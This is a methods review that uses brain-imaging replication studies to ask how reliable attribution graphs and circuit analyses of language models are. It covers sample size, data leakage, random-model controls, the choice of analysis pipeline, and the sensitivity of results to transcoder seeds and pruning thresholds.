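Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, measured the problem on a much larger scale. They combined three datasets of brain scans from about 50,000 people in total and correlated brain measures, such as the connection between two regions, with traits such as cognitive ability. Then they repeatedly drew smaller samples to see what smaller studies would have found.

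In the 3,928 children with the cleanest scans, the median correlation was 0.01, and the largest 1% were at least 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in a second sample was 0.16. But the typical brain-imaging study has about 25 participants, and at that size the 99% confidence interval was plus or minus 0.52. Two research teams could therefore study the same association and reach opposite conclusions by chance.

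With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the usual threshold, so any significant association will look at least two and a half times as strong as the largest one that Marek and colleagues could replicate. A second study will probably find a weaker correlation, closer to the true value, and count as a failed replication. In samples below 500, only about 5% of significant associations were significant again in a new sample of the same size, compared with 25% when each sample had 1,964 people.

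Correcting for multiple tests makes this exaggeration worse, because only the most inflated results pass a stricter threshold. To detect a correlation of 0.06 four times out of five, a study needs about 2,200 people without the correction and 9,500 with it. The correction is still necessary to avoid false discoveries, but it doesn't remove the need for a larger sample.

### When smaller samples are enough

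Spisak, Bingel and Wager replied to Marek and colleagues in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (2023), arguing that brain studies need thousands of people when they test single connections, but not always when they use models that combine many of them. Marek and colleagues had tested some of these models on the same data used to train them, which makes the models look too accurate. Using cross-validation instead, Spisak and colleagues found that 75 to 500 people were enough to replicate predictions of five of the six traits they tested, including age and cognitive ability.

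In their *Reply to* (2023), Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues ran the same code on a larger and more varied group of children from 21 sites. Of 64 associations, 31% replicated with 1,000 people in the training sample, 14% with 500, and none with 75. They also pointed to a contest to detect autism from brain scans, in which teams' cross-validated scores rose the longer they worked with the data. The models with the best cross-validated scores did worse on data the organizers had held back.

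The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the sample a study needs depends mainly on the size of the effect. According to Spisak and colleagues, a model that explains 1% of the variation in a trait needs about 800 people to replicate reliably, and one that explains 2% needs about 400. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* found a similar pattern in anatomical networks. With up to 425 people in the first sample, 21 of 58 associations replicated. Associations that needed more than 400 people explained less than 2% of the variation, too little to be of much practical use.

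Attribution graphs seem to be in a better position, because about 64 steps of each kind are enough to detect a medium difference four times out of five. A medium difference is the smallest that Zhao and colleagues reported for individual GSM8K metrics. Measuring accuracy precisely is harder. So is showing that the accuracy doesn't come from text length or another confounder, because a larger sample doesn't remove confounding.

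Study design also affects how many examples are needed. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 77,695 scans from 63 studies. Fewer than 100 people were enough to replicate the link between age and brain volume when the sample was mostly young and old people, compared with about 200 when most were near the middle of the age range.

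Researchers who study language models can similarly collect equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as Guo and colleagues did with 500 of each per dataset. This narrows the margin of error without changing the AUROC, as long as they sample at random within each group. If they pick very easy questions for the right answers and very hard ones for the wrong answers, the AUROC will be higher than in ordinary use.

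Kang and colleagues also found that scanning the same people again can make associations easier or harder to detect. A second scan made the effect of age on brain volume easier to detect in one dataset. But in a study of children, repeated scans weakened many associations between brain structure and traits such as test scores. Children with larger brains tended to score higher, but changes in a child's score between visits were only weakly related to changes in brain volume. The usual statistical models averaged these two relationships, so Kang and colleagues recommend estimating them separately. The matched pairs of right and wrong answers described earlier avoid the equivalent problem in language models.

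### When test data leak into training

Even a large test set is misleading if information from it reaches the classifier beforehand, a problem called data leakage. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, deliberately introduced five kinds of leakage into predictions from brain networks. One of the worst was selecting the most predictive connections from all the data before dividing it into training and test sets. For attention problems, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from about zero to nearly 0.5. Including some people in both sets also inflated the results considerably, while other kinds of leakage had little effect. The inflation was worse in small datasets.

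A researcher could easily make the equivalent mistake with attribution graphs by using all the graphs to pick the ten metrics that differ most between right and wrong answers, and only then setting aside a test set. The classifier wouldn't be trained on the test labels, but those labels would already have affected which metrics it uses.

In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined a system for diagnosing autism that had a balanced accuracy of 0.999. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on patients and controls, so guessing scores 0.5.) They found five leaks. The largest came from two sets of screening questionnaires in which the "diagnosis" was a cutoff on the total score, so the classifier could reproduce it by adding up its inputs. Removing the questionnaires lowered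 balanced accuracy by 0.362. In another, the developers had used the test hospital's data to decide which version of the model to keep.

After Ubaida and colleagues closed all five leaks and tested each model on hospitals it had not seen, the best system reached 0.632. The graph neural network did no better than a support vector machine, an older and simpler classifier that received only about a quarter of the connections. In a separate test, a graph network revealed which people had been in its training data more accurately (an AUROC of 0.71) than it detected autism (0.61).

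Zhao and colleagues compared three types of classifier. Gradient boosting, which they used for their main results, didn't have the highest AUROC on any task, so choosing the classifier after seeing the test scores doesn't seem to have improved those results.

### What counts as one example

Related examples contain less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a dataset has $n$ examples in groups of $m$, and examples in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number for estimating an average is

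$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If steps of the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, then 1,000 steps from 100 problems provide about as much information as 270 independent steps. Adding new problems would increase that number much more than generating more steps per problem, which would help very little.

The Boolean test is less vulnerable to this than it seems. Because Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first wrong step, each solution contains at most one, and the 51 wrong steps come from 51 different problems. The interval of 0.68 to 0.84 is therefore about right for new Boolean problems of the same kind. Zhao and colleagues say they split the data randomly into training and test sets, but they don't say whether they kept the steps of each problem together. The other steps of a faulty solution are all labeled "correct", so seeing them in training wouldn't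 help a classifier spot the wrong one. Still, keeping all the steps of a problem in the same set would remove the doubt.

Marek and colleagues took this precaution by placing siblings in the same half of the data. For language models, the equivalent of a family would include every step of a problem, every rewording of a prompt and every answer sampled from that prompt.

What counts as one example also depends on the claim. A researcher needs many Boolean problems to show that a classifier detects wrong Boolean steps in Llama, but many tasks to show that it detects reasoning errors in Llama. Zhao and colleagues had three tasks. A claim about language models in general requires many models, each with its own transcoders. Zhao and colleagues tested one model, and Guo and colleagues tested two, on three similar datasets.

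With so few tasks, agreement between them is weak evidence. If a metric had no general relationship with errors and its direction on each task were random, it would have the same direction on all three tasks a quarter of the time. The chance of full agreement falls below 5% only with six or more unrelated tasks. More prompts from the same tasks don't help, since 100,000 arithmetic expressions are still one task.

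A classifier meant for new tasks therefore needs to be tested on tasks absent from its training data, as Ubaida and colleagues did when they held out whole hospitals. When Zhao and colleagues held out whole tasks, most of the signal disappeared.

### What would a random model score?

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the pictures. This analysis tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

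*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for language models. Researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, run the same analysis, and compare the scores. A method that finds the same "explanation" in the random model hasn't detected anything the real one learned. Repeating this with $B$ random models gives a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random models that score at least as high as the real one}\}}{B + 1}$$

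If none of 20 random models matches the real one, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper tried this on BERT, an older language model, using probes that predict from its activations whether a film review is positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish their accuracy at any layer from that of probes trained on 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still passes on much of the information in its input, including which words a review contains, and a probe may need nothing more. In a second test, on grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only probes on the real model's middle layers did better than those on the random models.

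Correcting for multiple tests would have been enough to remove the false positives in the salmon study. It would not be enough for BERT, because the probes really were accurate, and attributing that accuracy to what BERT had learned would still be a mistake.

Structural metrics can also reflect how researchers build a graph. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* warns that small-world properties may come from using correlations as edges. If one brain region's activity correlates strongly with a second's, and the second's with a third's, the first and third usually correlate too, which completes a triangle and raises clustering. The same concern applies to the graphs of attention heads described earlier, which also use correlations as edges.

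For attribution graphs, the control would use the same texts and labels. A researcher would feed Llama's solutions to a version of Llama with random weights, build a graph for every step, and train a new classifier on the metrics. If this classifier matched the original's AUROC of 0.70 on GSM8K, the metrics would be responding to properties of the text, such as its length or the type of step, and not to anything Llama had computed. If it scored close to 0.5, this explanation would be much less likely. Zhao and colleagues compared their classifier with a dummy that ignores the graphs, which scored between 0.48 and 0.51, but this shows only that their classifier does better than guessing. No study of attribution graphs appears to have reported the random-model test.

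The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Transcoders trained on the real model don't fit a random one, so each random model needs its own set, and training 20 sets for a model like Llama would be a very large job. Shuffling the labels takes far less computing, because the researcher only has to retrain the classifier on existing metrics. But shuffling tests only whether the metrics are related to errors at all, and a metric that simply tracked text length could pass. A single random model couldn't give a useful p-value, but it would still show roughly how much of the AUROC remains when the model has learned nothing.

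## How much do brain-network metrics change with the analysis pipeline?

The choice of pipeline can reverse a result. Luppi, Gellersen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics*, ran 768 pipelines on the same scans to see whether brain networks change under anesthesia. They used two datasets: 85 pipelines gave the expected result in both, 38 gave the opposite in both, and 455 showed no significant difference in either. Even with a fixed pipeline, many metrics differ as much between two scans of one person as between people. Building attribution graphs involves similar choices, so the brain studies suggest what to check there.

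### From a scan to a metric

An fMRI scan records a signal from many thousands of points in the brain every second or two. To turn these recordings into a graph, a researcher must make at least five choices.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Noise removal | Correct for head motion and other artifacts; subtract the brain-wide average signal or keep it |
| Region map | Anatomical or functional regions, from about 90 to 1,000 of them |
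| Connection measure | Correlation, partial correlation or mutual information |
| Threshold | A fixed cutoff, a fixed density or a rule that adapts to each brain |
| Edge type | Binary (present or absent) or weighted by strength |

There are reasonable arguments for most of these options. Global signal regression, which subtracts the brain-wide average, removes much of the noise from movement and breathing, but it can also remove real brain activity and create negative correlations. Partial correlation measures what two regions share after accounting for all the others, so it is less likely to link two regions only because a third drives both. Mutual information also captures nonlinear relationships, but it doesn't distinguish positive from negative ones.

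In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams used the same workflow. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. For each of three others, only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so a reader's conclusion could have depended on which team's report they read.

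Many teams that disagreed had produced similar maps of brain activity at an earlier stage, so part of the disagreement probably arose in the last steps, such as setting a threshold and deciding which points belonged to a region. The study didn't involve networks, which also require choosing how to define nodes and edges.

### What happened with 768 pipelines

Luppi and colleagues combined two options for global signal regression, four types of region map, three map sizes, two connection measures, eight thresholding rules and two edge types. To avoid depending on any one metric, they compared whole networks using portrait divergence. This measure compares how many nodes each node can reach in one step, two steps and so on in two networks. It ranges from 0, when these counts are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

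The study used repeated scans of 25 people in New York (45 minutes and about 11 months apart), 18 in Cambridge (two to four weeks) and 46 from the Human Connectome Project (one to 11 months). Two further groups, of 15 and 16 people, were scanned once awake and once under the anesthetic propofol. A good pipeline had to meet five requirements in all the relevant datasets.

| Requirement | Pipelines that met it |
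|---|---|
| Repeated scans of a person give similar networks (best fifth of all pipelines) | 154 |
| Anesthesia changes the network more than a repeated scan does | 85 |
| For at least half of the people, their own two networks are more alike than different people's networks | 609 |
| Differences between scans don't correlate with differences in head motion | 566 |
| No network loses all its edges | 700 |
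| All five | 9 |

Two scans of the same person differed more than five times as much with the worst pipelines as with the best. Scans taken 45 minutes apart could differ more with a poor pipeline than scans taken almost a year apart did with a good one. The ranking of pipelines was fairly consistent across datasets, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97, so a pipeline's quality doesn't seem to depend much on which group of people is scanned.

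All nine successful pipelines used ordinary correlation and weighted edges. Five also used a thresholding rule called orthogonal minimum spanning trees. This rule first finds the strongest set of edges that connects every region without forming a loop, sets those edges aside, and repeats the search on the rest. It then keeps the number of sets that best balances short paths against few edges. Stavros Dimitriadis, one of Luppi's coauthors, helped devise this rule, but an unconnected team also found it to be the most reliable, as described below.

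A pipeline could include good options and still perform poorly. Nearly all the pipelines that gave the opposite result for anesthesia also used weighted edges, but with a fixed cutoff for connection strength. A fixed cutoff lets the number of edges vary from scan to scan, and most metrics depend on that number.

Still, a success rate of 9 in 768 somewhat overstates the problem. The first requirement excludes four fifths of the pipelines by design, and relaxing it to admit the best half raises the number of successes to 35. The anesthesia groups were also small, with 15 or 16 people compared against 25. At that size, a difference has to be about 0.9 standard deviations to reach significance 80% of the time, so some rejected pipelines might have passed with more data.

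The head-motion requirement may have excluded some pipelines by chance. In any one dataset, between 17 and 59 pipelines showed a significant correlation with motion. About 38 of the 768 would do so even if motion had no effect.

Luppi and colleagues warn that replication could increase researchers' confidence in a false result, and that pooling studies wouldn't correct it, because 38 pipelines gave the wrong answer in two datasets. The warning is sound, but the two tests were not fully independent because both compared the anesthesia scans with the same repeated scans from New York. A pipeline that exaggerated the differences between the New York scans could fail both tests for that reason.

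### What test-retest reliability measures

Researchers usually measure how stable a metric is by scanning the same people twice and calculating the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

$$ICC = \frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w}$$

Here $V_b$ is the variance between people and $V_w$ is the variance between repeated scans of the same person. Suppose three people have two scans each, and a researcher computes two metrics.

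| Person | Metric A, first scan | Metric A, second scan | Metric B, first scan | Metric B, second scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Carla | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Each person's value changes by 0.2 between scans on both metrics, so $V_w$ is 0.02. On metric A, the three people's averages are 2.1, 2.4 and 2.7, with a variance of 0.09. Scan-to-scan noise accounts for 0.01 of this (half of $V_w$, since each average combines two scans), which leaves 0.08 for $V_b$. The ICC is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 0.80. On metric B, the averages are 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5, with a variance of 0.01. Noise accounts for all of it, so $V_b$ and the ICC are both zero.

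Both metrics are equally steady, but only metric A distinguishes the three people. Researchers often call an ICC below 0.4 poor or low and one above 0.75 excellent, though the labels vary.

A low ICC limits how well a metric can detect a disease. If patients and healthy people differ by one standard deviation in a metric's stable values, an error-free measurement would have an AUROC of 0.76. The AUROC falls to 0.74 with an ICC of 0.8 and to 0.62 with an ICC of 0.2.

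### Which metrics are stable

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2011) ran an early systematic test of 12 whole-brain metrics and six metrics of individual regions in *Graph Theoretical Analysis of Functional Brain Networks*, using the New York scans that Luppi and colleagues later reused. Most whole-brain metrics had an ICC below 0.4. With a common map of 90 anatomical regions, the ICC of the clustering coefficient stayed below 0.25 under every condition they tried. The most reliable whole-brain metric on this map was normalized path length, which divides a network's path length by that of a random network. Degree was the most reliable regional metric.

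They also added artificial noise to the correlations. Even a little noise strongly affected efficiency and the small-world metrics, while modularity was more resistant. The regional metrics were more robust than the whole-brain ones.

In *Test-Retest Reliability of Resting Brain Small-World Network Properties across Different Data Processing*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried to remove everyday sources of variation by having 16 volunteers live in a laboratory for five days without caffeine, alcohol or exercise. The volunteers slept on a fixed schedule and had three scans, all in the morning. The whole-brain metrics still had an average ICC of only 0.32 across eight pipelines. Normalized path length was again the most reliable, at 0.39, and the small-world index the least, at 0.19. Among the regional metrics, efficiency averaged 0.33, degree 0.31 and betweenness 0.18.

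The weakest metrics have more sources of error. Noise in either clustering or path length can affect the small-world index, and Wu and colleagues point out that a change in a distant connection can alter a region's betweenness.

Normalized path length reached an ICC of 0.71 in the best of the eight pipelines. With 16 people and three scans, the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.88. This ICC was also the highest of 56 combinations of metric and pipeline, so a new study would probably find a lower value.

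*Reproducibility of graph measures at the subject level using resting‐state fMRI* (Ran, Jamoulle and colleagues, 2020) reached a more favorable conclusion with 69 people scanned on two days. It measured the percentage change between scans instead of the ICC. In weighted networks, normalized whole-brain metrics changed by only 1% to 3% on average, so Ran and colleagues call them reproducible. But people also differed very little from one another on these metrics. The paper reports the spread of values on the first scan, which gives an estimate of how much two randomly chosen people would differ if the values follow a bell curve.

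| Normalized metric | Same person, two scans | Two different people (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Clustering | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Efficiency | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Betweenness | 3.3% | 2.8% |

Two scans of the same person therefore differed about as much as scans of two different people. These metrics resemble metric B in the example, because their changes are small but their ICC is near zero. The locations of hubs and modules were inconsistent even by Ran and colleagues' own measures. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the overlap between a person's two sets of hubs averaged 0.23 to 0.29, and the agreement between modules averaged 0.18 to 0.24.

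Jiang, He and colleagues (2023) report the most optimistic results in *Optimizing network neuroscience computation of individual differences in human spontaneous brain activity*. They calculated about 524,000 ICCs for 41 people from the Human Connectome Project, using 24 region maps, seven frequency ranges of the signal, four ways of converting correlations to positive weights and 12 thresholding rules. In the best pipeline, every whole-brain metric had an ICC above 0.8 except modularity, which had an ICC of 0.46. The most reliable thresholding rule on average was orthogonal minimum spanning trees.

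These figures are probably too high, because Jiang and colleagues chose the best pipeline and measured its reliability on the same 41 people. They confirmed their main findings using different software for the initial processing of the scans, but reliability was generally lower. The scans were also unusually good, with about 29 minutes of data per person each day, compared with six or seven minutes per scan in the three smaller studies by Wang, Ran and Wu and their colleagues.

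### Where the studies disagree

In Wang and colleagues' real data, whole-brain metrics were more reliable in binary networks than in weighted ones, but only with one of three region maps. Their simulation favored weighted networks, as did the four later studies that compared the two. Most of the evidence therefore supports weighted networks.

The choice of region map is harder to settle because the studies offer no general rule. Luppi and colleagues found that the type of map made little difference to a pipeline's overall rank. Jiang and colleagues found that including regions below the cortex, the brain's outer layer, made a large difference. The best map with these regions had an average ICC of 0.67, against 0.36 for the best map without them. Wu and colleagues found that a map with 90 regions gave more reliable whole-brain metrics than one with 264, but less reliable regional metrics.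 These results don't directly contradict one another, since the studies used different maps.

Results also differ on thresholds. In *Test-retest reliability of the human functional connectome over consecutive days*, Tozzi, Fleming and colleagues (2020) measured how reliable individual connections were in 833 people from the Human Connectome Project. When they kept only correlations above 0.2, most connections that passed the cutoff in one session failed it in the other. Keeping a fixed share of the strongest connections worked better, but a typical connection passed consistently only if they kept about half of all connections. They advise against thresholding by strength in biomarker studies. However, some of Luppi and colleagues' nine successful pipelines kept only the strongest 5% or 10%. A network's overall pattern may be fairly stable even if many of the connections near the cutoff change.

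Small samples could explain some of these disagreements. Wang and colleagues found that some whole-brain metrics were more reliable over 11 months than over 45 minutes, which is hard to explain biologically. With 25 people and two scans, an ICC of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.68, so the higher reliability over 11 months could easily be due to chance.

### Why a reliable metric can still be wrong

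A metric is reliable if it gives similar results when researchers repeat the measurement, and valid if it measures what they want to measure. A reliable metric can still be invalid, because some artifacts are as stable as the brain itself. For example, a person who fidgets in the scanner today will probably fidget next month, so a metric that mostly reflects head motion could have a high ICC.

Removing a stable artifact such as head motion can lower a metric's ICC even when the metric becomes a better measure of brain organization. Suppose stable differences in brain organization contribute 2 units to a metric's variance, stable differences in head motion contribute 4, and random noise contributes 4. The ICC is 6/10, or 0.60. If a researcher removes the effect of motion completely, the ICC falls to 2/6, or 0.33, but the share of the variance that reflects brain organization rises from 20%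 to 33%.

Tozzi and colleagues found that global signal regression, a disputed preprocessing step, lowered the median ICC of individual connections from 0.41–0.47, depending on the map, to 0.31–0.39. They suggest that it removes genuine differences between people, but removing stable noise would also lower the ICC. Seven of Luppi and colleagues' nine successful pipelines used global signal regression, though it made no significant difference to average rank across all 768 pipelines.

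Jiang and colleagues' recommendation to use faster fluctuations in the signal raises a similar question. Their best pipeline used 0.22 to 0.61 cycles per second, well above the usual 0.01 to 0.08. Adults at rest typically breathe about once every three to five seconds, a rate largely within the faster range. Some of the added reliability could therefore come from stable differences in how people breathe, although standard processing removes some of the noise from breathing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that physiological noise and head motion can be highly reliable, and say validity must be the final goal.

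To test validity, researchers need a case where they know what the metric should show. Luppi and colleagues used anesthesia. A pipeline that always produced the same network would agree perfectly between scans, but it would fail the anesthesia test because it couldn't detect any change.

### What helps, and what it costs

Using weighted edges is the easiest improvement because it requires no new data, but the gain is modest. In Luppi and colleagues' overall ranking, where a lower number is better, weighted pipelines had an average rank of 331 and binary ones 400. Weighted metrics are harder to interpret, because a change can come from the strength of the connections as well as from their arrangement.

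More scanning helps too. Tozzi and colleagues describe a consensus that longer scans give more reliable networks. If the noise in $m$ scans is independent, the ICC of their average is

$$ICC_m = \frac{m \cdot ICC}{1 + (m-1) \cdot ICC}$$

A metric with an ICC of 0.32, the average in Wu and colleagues' study, would require nine scans to reach 0.8. The scans would take about an hour in total, but doing them all in one session might not be enough, because Metzen and colleagues' metrics were very consistent within a session and much less so between days. The nine scans might therefore require nine visits, which would be expensive and impractical for many patients.

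Averaging related measurements from the same scan takes far fewer resources. Tozzi and colleagues averaged all the connections within each of 12 known brain networks, such as the visual network. The ICCs of these averages ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, compared with a median of 0.41 for single connections on the same region map. But averaging hides differences between connections in the same network and obscures the few that are highly reliable on their own.

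Agreeing on a pipeline before looking at the results makes studies easier to compare and prevents researchers from trying many pipelines and reporting the most favorable one. But if everyone adopts a bad pipeline, such as one of the 38 misleading ones, they will all make the same mistake. Luppi and colleagues published a searchable table of all 13,824 of their evaluations to help researchers choose. They tested only healthy adults at rest and caution that the best pipeline may be different for patients.

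Researchers can also run many pipelines and report how the result varies, which is called multiverse analysis. This takes much more computing. Jiang and colleagues' comparison used more than 1.7 million core-hours, or almost 200 years on a single processor core, though an ordinary study would try far fewer combinations.

Combining the results is harder. Of Luppi and colleagues' 768 pipelines, 455 showed no significant difference in either dataset, so a majority vote would have led to the conclusion that anesthesia has no detectable effect. They suggest discarding pipelines that fail basic checks before running the multiverse analysis on the rest.

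## How much do attribution graphs change with the way they are built?

The individual nodes and edges of an attribution graph change a lot depending on how it is built. If researchers retrain the transcoders from a different random starting point, most features can have no close counterpart in the new set. Even with the same transcoders, two graphs pruned differently may share only a third of their combined edges. A structural metric such as density could still stay about the same, but most research so far compares edges rather than metrics.

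### Transcoder type

In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to several layers, which can make paths look shorter than they are. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this design on a small Boolean model with a known computation. The model worked in several steps, but the transcoder could replace them with a sum of single steps that produced the same output.

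Suppose a model recognizes Texas in layer 5 and retrieves Austin in layer 10. Separate transcoders for each layer need two active features, one per step. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single layer 5 feature that supplies "Texas" to the output of layer 5 and "Austin" to the output of layer 10. Training usually penalizes active features, so it favors the single feature, and the graph shows one step where the model took two. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that the two designs sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behavior in real language models.

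Zhao and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, so a replication with cross-layer transcoders might find shorter paths for both right and wrong answers, or a smaller difference in path length between the two.

Separate transcoders can also misrepresent a computation. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, describes a one-layer model that computes the absolute value of a number. Two neurons are enough for this, one for positive inputs and one for negative. Even here, a transcoder can learn to produce the same outputs in a different way.

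### Training seed, width and sparsity

Transcoder training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders with different seeds and widths (numbers of features) for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. At each width, they looked for features that closely matched a feature in a transcoder trained with another seed.

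| Features in the transcoder | Features with a close match | Share of all features | Share of feature activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 25% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% |

As transcoders get wider, the number of features with a close match after retraining grows, but much more slowly than the total number of features. Zhao and colleagues' transcoders for Llama had about 131,000 features each. If the results for Gemma carried over to Llama, almost four fifths of the feature activity behind one of their graphs would come from features without a close match.

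Many of the matched features were near copies of single neurons in the original model. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only these "neuron features" recur from seed to seed. This conclusion holds fairly well for the narrowest transcoder, where neuron features made up 78% of the matched features, but less well for the widest, where they made up 48%. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers with every set of transcoders tested except one, compared with at most 33% in early layers. The late part of a graph is therefore probably more reproducible than the early part.

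*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports similar seed dependence in sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input instead of predicting a block's output from its input. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the two features read from nearly the same direction and wrote to nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each). In Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds for the smaller model, about 35% of features still appeared in only one.

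Overlap was lower for autoencoders that were wider or let more features be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the most active features depended more on the seed than those that penalize total activity. Zhao and colleagues' transcoders also cap the number of active features, which limits how many nodes each token can have.

The mismatch may matter less than one would expect from these numbers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features of sparse autoencoders carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. Unstable features have little effect individually, but together they cover directions that recur across seeds.

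Retraining the transcoder might hardly affect the metrics if the stable features determine most of a graph's shape. But one transcoder might cover a group of directions with two active features and another with five. The second transcoder's graph would then have more nodes, even though the model's computation was the same.

Researchers can avoid the seed problem by using the model's own neurons as nodes, as Arora and colleagues did, because neurons require no further training. But neurons are less specific. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features and neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did.

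### The output token

A researcher also has to choose which output token to trace. Graphs for different tokens describe different computations, so differences between them aren't measurement error, unlike differences between seeds. The stability studies in this section don't measure the effect of this choice, but it can matter. Zhao and colleagues' classifier did worse on arithmetic with graphs from one step earlier.

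Even a single position has more than one possible target. One can trace the score of "Austin", or the difference between the scores of "Austin" and "Houston", as Tan and colleagues did with right and wrong tokens. A feature for "name of a Texas city" that adds 3 to both scores has an edge of weight 3 to the target in the first graph and no edge to it in the second. The graphs could therefore have different hubs even with the same transcoders, prompt and position.

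### Node and edge thresholds

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured the effect of pruning on attribution graphs directly. The experiment used short factual prompts, 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh built one graph per prompt and pruned it in nine ways, varying the share of influence that the remaining nodes and edges had to account for. The measure of overlap was the Jaccard index:

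$$J = \frac{\text{edges in both versions}}{\text{edges in at least one version}}$$

The index averaged 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama over all pairs of versions. If two versions have the same number of edges, an index of 0.33 means that half of each version's edges are missing from the other.

These figures are low partly because Parekh deliberately combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa. For example, one setting kept nodes up to 60% of the influence and edges up to 99%, and another used 90% and 95%. When one setting is stricter than another on both thresholds, its graph lies inside the other's. Two analysts who stay close to the usual 80% for nodes and 98% for edges would probably get more similar graphs.

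Parekh's remedy is to keep only the edges that survive all nine prunings. This would be pointless if the settings were nested, because the result would always be the strictest version. The consensus graph had about a fortieth as many edges as all nine versions combined, but it retained 81% of the full graph's total edge weight for Gemma and 89% for Llama. However, for 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, an equally large random selection from the combined edges retained at least as much.

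Parekh used patching to test whether the consensus nodes affect the model's output. He took two prompts with different answers, copied the activations of the consensus nodes from the first prompt into the model's run on the second, and measured how far the output scores moved toward the first answer. Over 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes. Patching all the nodes that appeared in any version produced a shift of 34.2, so the consensus nodes accounted for 57% of that.

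Strangely, though, nodes chosen to match the consensus nodes in influence produced a shift of only 1.6, less than random nodes did. In another analysis, an edge's stability had a correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of removing it, so an edge that survives every pruning may not matter much to the answer.

Pruning the graph nine ways and finding the consensus took 0.19 seconds, which added about 5% to the time needed to build the graph. A study of structural metrics could therefore report results at many thresholds with little extra computing time.

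### Rewording the prompt

The best evidence on wording comes from circuit discovery, a related method for finding the part of a model responsible for a task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Unlike an attribution graph, a circuit usually summarizes many prompts, and its nodes are typically whole attention heads and MLP blocks rather than features. An edge belongs to the circuit if replacing its signal with one from a different prompt changes the model's performance on the task. But both methods score edges and discard the weak ones, so small changes in the scores can alter which edges remain.

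*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three simple language tasks. Circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.80. Resampling the original prompts at random, with repeats allowed, gave an overlap of only 0.56. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

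The strength of an edge varied from prompt to prompt. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's strength was often about half its average. With the faster approximation that researchers normally use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

Averaging over many prompts can hide the effect of wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, therefore found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement. This is closer to an attribution graph, which describes a single prompt. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped heavily, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template in other tasks and in a second model.

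A model can use different components for the same task when the wording changes, so some variation between graphs reflects real differences in computation that a better method wouldn't remove. A metric could also appear to detect errors when it only detects the template in which errors are most common.

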